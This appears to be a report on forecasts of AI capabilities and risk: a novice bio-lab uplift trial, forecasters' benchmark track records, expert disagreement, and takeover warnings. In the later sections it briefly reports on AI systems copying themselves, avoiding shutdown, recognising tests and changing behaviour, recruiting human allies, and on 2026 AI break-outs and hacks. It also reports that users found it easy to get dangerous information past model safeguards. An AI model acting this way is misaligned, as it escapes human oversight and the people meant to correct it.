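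How well forecasters predicted the trial's results also had little to do with their views on the larger risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters initially put that risk at 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%, and later lowered their estimate to 0.10%. The initial gap was small compared with the spread within the whole group, where the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so the results may not explain all of the narrowing.

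Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters therefore thought that a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. Anyone proposing a scenario in which novices' new skills make epidemics five times as likely would need to explain why the other obstacles matter less than these forecasters thought.

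### What the trial leaves open

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

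The trial's set-up could lead it to overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a laboratory, equipment and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and most were new to using AI for this kind of work. METR accepts, in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

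The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level biology could gain more from AI than complete beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In the trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but this is a weak test because nearly all the participants had very little experience. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run, partly because success at new research is harder to define.

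By late 2026, the trial's most serious limitation is that it tested old models. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the older models did. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

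Those predictions now look cautious, though the forecasters had expected too much of AI in 2025. In the DNA task, 60 of the 77 people with AI got as far as requesting materials. If newer models had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This calculation is optimistic and covers only one of the three tasks, but it shows how correcting the advice could raise the success rate even if people's manual skills didn't improve.

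Only another trial can settle this, and the first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly.

### Whether safeguards would keep the risk down

The experts in the first survey were fairly optimistic about prevention. They considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but companies had to keep the most capable models private and make their restrictions hard to get around, and firms selling synthetic DNA and similar materials had to check their customers and orders. With both protections in place, the median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

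That forecast depends on governments imposing the rules and on the rules working. It doesn't apply if a company lets anyone download an equally capable model. The filters of mid-2025 were much weaker than those the experts were asked to imagine. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite their safeguards.

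METR argues that companies should build and test better filters before a trial shows they need them, because the work takes months. Researchers could also measure how well the filters work instead of relying on forecasts. Participants in Active Site's trial used models without filters, so a repeat of the trial could add a third group that uses the same models with the filters on.

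## How accurate have the panels been about AI capabilities?

Forecasters overestimated AI in Active Site's laboratory trial, but they have more often underestimated it, especially its scores on tests. The best evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025.

### Four results that few forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

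| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the Olympiad question had been yes-or-no, the Brier score, which is the squared error, would have been (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts gave the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their penalty is only about an eighth smaller, because Brier scores differ little between two forecasts that are both badly wrong.

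Anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to make all four mistakes, so the mistakes were not independent. The results are strong evidence that forecasters misjudged that one trend, but weaker evidence that they habitually underestimate AI.

An earlier contest suggests that forecasters can keep underestimating AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023, partly about the same MATH test. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind were the furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

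### Why the two groups still tied

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology, where progress was slow. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

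Many of the other questions did little to separate the groups, because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and almost any sensible forecaster would have done well on them. This also explains why individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Until a rare disaster happens, a rule that gives it almost no chance gets a nearly perfect score every year, slightly better than a thoughtful forecaster who says 3%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a similar result from politics, where experts did worse than crude extrapolation over many years.

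The tournament's forecasters did beat a sample of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend.

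A median helps when people make different mistakes, because those who are too high and those who are too low partly cancel out. It helps much less when they all make the same mistake. Suppose the right answer to a question is 50:

| | Five forecasts | Average individual error | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in both directions | 20, 35, 45, 70, 90 | 22 | 5 |
| Everyone too low | 10, 15, 25, 30, 40 | 26 | 25 |

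The tournament's AI forecasts look more like the second row. Adding more forecasters with the same view of AI would not have made the forecasts much more accurate.

### How LEAP's forecasts have fared

LEAP's panellists began forecasting in 2025, when they could already see how much previous forecasters had missed. In its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, they predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the survey's results.

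AI thus reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early, but the test was very small. A reader of the institute's post noted that the section had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so a few lucky solutions could have made the forecasts look much more or less accurate. The forecasters also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

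In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, respondents forecast METR's time horizons at 80% reliability. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

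The experts' figure implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. But by then horizons were doubling about every four months. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to about 6 hours by the end of 2026. The panel's forecast resembles an extrapolation of the longer-term average, when the recent pace was the better guide.

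The panel also forecast when AI would complete tasks of at least eight hours with 80% success. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts' two medians imply a doubling time of seven months in 2026 and then roughly three years. The two medians can come from different experts, so it's possible that no single expert believed this, but a panel that expects such a sharp slowdown should have a reason for it.

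By November, the eight-hour forecast looked much too late. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success, so it doesn't settle a question about 80% success. But if the 80% horizon had kept doubling every 3.6 to four months after the May result, it would have passed eight hours in October 2026. That date would be too early if Mythos was unusually far ahead of the trend.

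The time-horizon measurements are uncertain. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because the existing tasks were too easy. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons, allowing for more error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Forecasts of the doubling time are therefore easier to check than forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon.

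Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A model reached about 12 hours the next month. Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. In November, METR measured 27 hours, much closer to the original forecast, though it had changed the tasks in the meantime.

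### A solution that may not count until 2028

LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said about 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

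On 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. If LEAP's question is taken to be about what AI could do, the median expert expected too little.

But the answer depends on more than AI's capability. The question resolves as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports, the question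 resolves as "no".

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, checked the Clay Institute's rules before forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

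Under those rules, the institute could not recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028, or even later if OpenAI's announcement didn't count as qualifying publication. If LEAP waited for that recognition, the 2027 question would resolve as "no", and the median expert's 10% forecast would get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.01, even though AI had solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. But LEAP's terms require credible reports of a solution rather than a prize, so an earlier statement from the Clay Institute might be enough for a "yes".

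The 2030 forecast could also turn out well only because the institute is slow to confirm solutions. It took seven years after publication to confirm that the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to fall, had met its conditions. With the same delay, it would not recognize the Navier–Stokes solution until 2033. By 2040, the answer will almost certainly be "yes", in which case the median expert's 60% would score 0.16 and Mayland's 80% would score 0.04.

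Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* (2026) reports a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes solution. The dispute should matter little for LEAP's question, which is whether AI contributed substantially, regardless of whose AI or whose idea it was.

The panellists' one good clue came in January 2025, when the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts usually ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. The head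 of DeepMind was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although a different company published the solution. One success doesn't make company leaders reliable, but it shows that forecasters can go wrong by ignoring people who can see unreleased work.

### How far the underestimation goes

Some forecasters have predicted test scores well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes at the end of the year.

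| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
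| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters had an easier task than the 2022 participants, since they looked only a year ahead and some already knew how well OpenAI's new o3 model had scored. They were also unusually enthusiastic about AI, which helps in a year of rapid progress. Even so, they show that people can forecast benchmarks without a consistent bias. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they underestimated AI's score by 20 percentage points. They also predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern about technology.

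Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high". The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with such weapons. In the laboratory trial that summer, however, novices showed no significant benefit from AI.

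Forecasters have sometimes overestimated how much AI helps people at work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who were working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%, but the programmers took 19% longer with AI.

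The programmers also misjudged AI's effect on their working time. They expected it to save them 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them, including some that forecasters now use to estimate the pace of AI research.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. Many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. Since those were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most, METR thought the true benefit was larger than the trial measured.

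By the autumn, METR was estimating much larger effects inside Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate covers a whole company's progress, so it isn't comparable with the time one programmer takes, and it depends heavily on judgment. But it suggests that the experts in 2025 may have been right to expect large benefits from AI at work, but expected them too soon.

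Progress on tests is still a poor guide to performance in other work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measurements with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

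Naam's comparison limits what anyone can infer from the forecasters' record, but it doesn't refute METR, which measures self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success and warns that real jobs are messier. The forecasters have mostly underestimated how soon AI would solve well-defined problems with answers a computer can check. That evidence doesn't support raising every forecast about AI by the same amount, least of all forecasts about persuasion, political strategy or laboratory work.

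### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped the tournament would show whose views about distant risks to trust. If accurate short-term forecasters had mostly been worried about human extinction, their worry would have deserved extra weight. In Epoch AI's survey, too, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected them later.

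So a good short-run record is not much reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 to the AI experts' 3%. The experts' better results on four AI measures don't vindicate their higher estimate either. The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, but predicting forecasts is a different skill from predicting events.

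The tournament could easily have missed a modest correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance in people's scores, which are based on only 38 questions. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the tournament would miss it about half the time. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more relevant, but four closely related results are too few to rank individuals.

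Some estimates of long-run risk still rest on better arguments than others, so the lack of a link doesn't make them all equally good. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities have not necessarily underestimated its dangers by as much. They should now expect the capabilities in a takeover scenario to arrive sooner, but none of the 38 questions tested their doubts about whether AI would seek power or whether people could stop it.

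More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view long-run risk differently from those who don't.

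## Why do informed experts keep disagreeing?

Forecasters' track records haven't shown whose view of long-run AI risk to trust. Another approach is to bring together people who disagree and ask them to work out why.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents try to find out why they disagree. It published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 participants who were concerned about AI were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

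At the start of the project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the project's arguments.

The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged with one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They talked in writing and on video calls, which some participants in the 2022 tournament had wanted. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, though perhaps not perfectly. A reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left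 out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They looked for events whose outcomes would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates of catastrophe the most. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data and code behind the study, Eve gives a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her 3% wouldn't change if the attack happened, so the question has no value to her as a crux.

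A question can matter to both sides and still fail to bring them together. Suppose two people consider whether an outside evaluator will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The numbers here are invented:

| | Chance of the finding | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 60% | 26% | 11% | 20% |
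| Sceptic | 10% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The concerned person and the sceptic are 19.9 percentage points apart today. If the evaluator reports the finding, both become more worried, but the gap grows to about 25 points. If the evaluator doesn't report it, the gap shrinks to about 11. Each person expects the gap to close by the difference between the two people's probabilities for the finding, multiplied by how far the finding would move the other person. That is 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of a point, for the concerned person and 0.5 × 15, or 7.5 points, for the sceptic. So a question closes a gap only if people disagree about its answer and at least one of them would move a long way. The institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

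One of the strongest cruxes in the study, which closely resembled this example, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would affect their views, though theoretical arguments had not persuaded them. Concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Even so, the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. It is hard to say whether 5% is low, because nobody had measured AI questions this way before.

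Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one group. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of capability progress were weak cruxes for both groups, so a scenario author is unlikely to persuade sceptics with benchmark scores. The sceptics already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%.

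Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, so its main test is still to come. The break-outs and hacks by AI systems in July 2026 are close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but they don't show that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. LEAP found a hint of such a change, though in views about AI's impact rather than its risk. The gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster more than halved between its two surveys on the subject. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' most common answer moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". A year of AI progress may have brought these groups closer together than months of argument did.

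The two sides in the adversarial collaboration were much closer about the distant future. Concerned participants gave a median 40% chance, and sceptics 30%, that AI would have at least one severe effect within a thousand years. Some of this agreement arises because the question was broader and also counted large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. Different expectations about timing also matter. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

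Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side winning. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, and the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem. The sample included only people who had completed a project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

### Three questions that separate the forecasts

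Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI to three cruxes. The most basic is whether existing deep learning methods can reach AGI with more computing power and data. People who think so observe that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for the improvement to stop at a particular size. Others expect a shortage of good training text, which may run out between 2026 and 2032, or think current systems lack something essential, such as causal reasoning. The most sceptical also think current systems cannot invent the better designs that would replace them, so people will have to invent those designs.

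That version looks much weaker at the end of 2026, after AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Sarma and colleagues propose testing whether larger models perform reliably on new kinds of problem that need causal reasoning or many steps. The proofs were new and took many steps, but a computer can check a proof, and no comparable check exists for whether a new research programme is worth pursuing.

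Experts also disagree because they have different expectations of how fast AGI would spread through the economy. Those who expect it to spread quickly think that competition would force firms to adopt it and that very capable systems could solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect delay point to regulation, liability, public opposition and the time needed to build robots. Early evidence doesn't clearly favour either view. Danish data showed that AI had little effect on the labour market through early 2024, but electricity also took decades to show up in productivity figures. Sarma and colleagues doubt that current adoption figures can settle the matter.

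The last source of disagreement is how fast AI would improve once it matched people at key cognitive tasks. Some experts think AI will speed up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, and that the public will see the effects at each stage. Others think automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks inside a company before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. Seeing AI do a growing share of research wouldn't settle this either, because companies may need the extra help just to maintain their current pace.

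Combinations of answers produce four recognisable positions:

| Position | Are current methods enough? | How fast will AI spread? | How fast will it improve after that? | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Probably fast | Very fast, as AI does the research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Moderate advocate of new methods | Not without some specific innovations | Uncertain | Gradually | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s |
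| Sceptical advocate of new methods | No, they will hit basic limits | Not specified | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slowly | Perhaps fast inside companies | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

An economic sceptic and a scaling maximalist can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about when it will transform employment.

These types are simplified, and people can hold other combinations of views. Someone might think current methods are enough to reach AGI but expect bottlenecks afterwards, and so might predict AGI in 2030 and no superintelligence until the 2040s.

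### How much of the disagreement is about AI?

In LEAP's early surveys, each expert's own uncertainty contributed about as much to the variation in forecasts as disagreement between experts did. Researchers separate the two by splitting the variance of the combined forecast. Suppose one forecaster expects the economy to grow by 2% and another by 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Combining their forecasts with equal weight gives a variance of 2, half from the forecasters' own uncertainty and half from the difference between their estimates.

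In LEAP's forecasts, experts disagreed more when they looked further ahead. Murphy and colleagues asked them what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI. Disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The total spread also grew almost fourfold, so the standard deviation of the disagreement rose from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

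A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago goes further. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with other groups. The economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and in each case. This let the researchers separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects:

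| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome at a given pace | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

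The figure in the last row is tiny because the economists did not expect AI's pace to change growth by much. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.0% to 2.6% otherwise. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds little more than 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. But even when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

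Karger and colleagues contrast this result with a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who concluded that the disagreement is about AI, not economics. Both findings could be right, but about different people. The economists gave rapid progress an average chance of only 14%, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. A disagreement between those economists and the head of an AI company could well be mostly about AI.

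The scenarios set a minimum standard for "rapid" progress but no maximum, so one economist might imagine AI that barely meets it and another might imagine superintelligence. The calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the economists' written explanations described broadly similar kinds of AI.

The percentages concern GDP growth, so they don't carry over to takeover risk. But the pattern resembles the dispute over Carlsmith's premises, in which forecasters differed most about what would happen after capable AI existed. Even if every economist adopted the same average view, about five-sixths of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts would remain.

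### Three positions at the end of 2026

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By "takeover" he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military.

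Christiano also estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and close to 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

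Christiano's argument depends on both what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, describes Christiano's concern that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public, so that people wouldn't know whom to resist. Christiano also notes that systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, gave a similarly bleak warning.

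People who have not always expected sudden change share this worry too. Sarma and colleagues use Christiano's writing from 2018 to illustrate the gradual view. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas the American economy grew by an average of about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Superintelligence within a year would leave very little time for that gradual stage.

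Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how soon it has large effects. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

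Their position is strong where a scenario requires millions of people to change how they work. It is less reassuring about a takeover that starts inside an AI company. On that point, they disagree with Christiano mainly about whether automated research would produce a system that a resilient society could not contain.

LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than Christiano expects superintelligence. Assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on that assumption, and about 20% without it. By contrast, Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the top AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expected AI to perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within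 one to two years.

These positions can coexist for years because an uneventful year is weak evidence against a warning. Suppose someone considers two forecasters equally credible. One puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, and the other puts it at 1%. The first forecaster's credibility falls only from 50% to 40% if the year passes without superintelligence, but rises to 97% if it arrives. And if companies slow down, as Christiano wants them to, the year won't test his forecast, because he assumed they wouldn't.

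### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from different definitions. LEAP's AGI must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. If AI fell short in just one occupation, LEAP's AGI could arrive years after AI reached Amodei's standard. Wording can have an even larger effect. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time needed for adoption probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

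Different definitions can't explain the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration, however, because its two groups forecast the same precisely worded catastrophe and their final forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

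Differences between the experts who accept an invitation and those who decline could distort a panel's average. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Reweighting the responses to match the invited group barely changed the main results, and computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. This is good evidence that selection didn't drive LEAP's early findings. But reweighting corrects only for traits the researchers measured. The early surveys also mostly covered progress and adoption, and selection might matter more for questions about catastrophe.

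The adversarial collaboration selected participants because they disagreed, so its estimates of 20% and 0.12% show how far apart informed people can be, but not how many hold either view.

Company leaders' financial interests give readers a reason to check their claims. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. Firms may also spend because they fear falling behind competitors. Much of the evidence about how far AI has automated research comes from the same companies.

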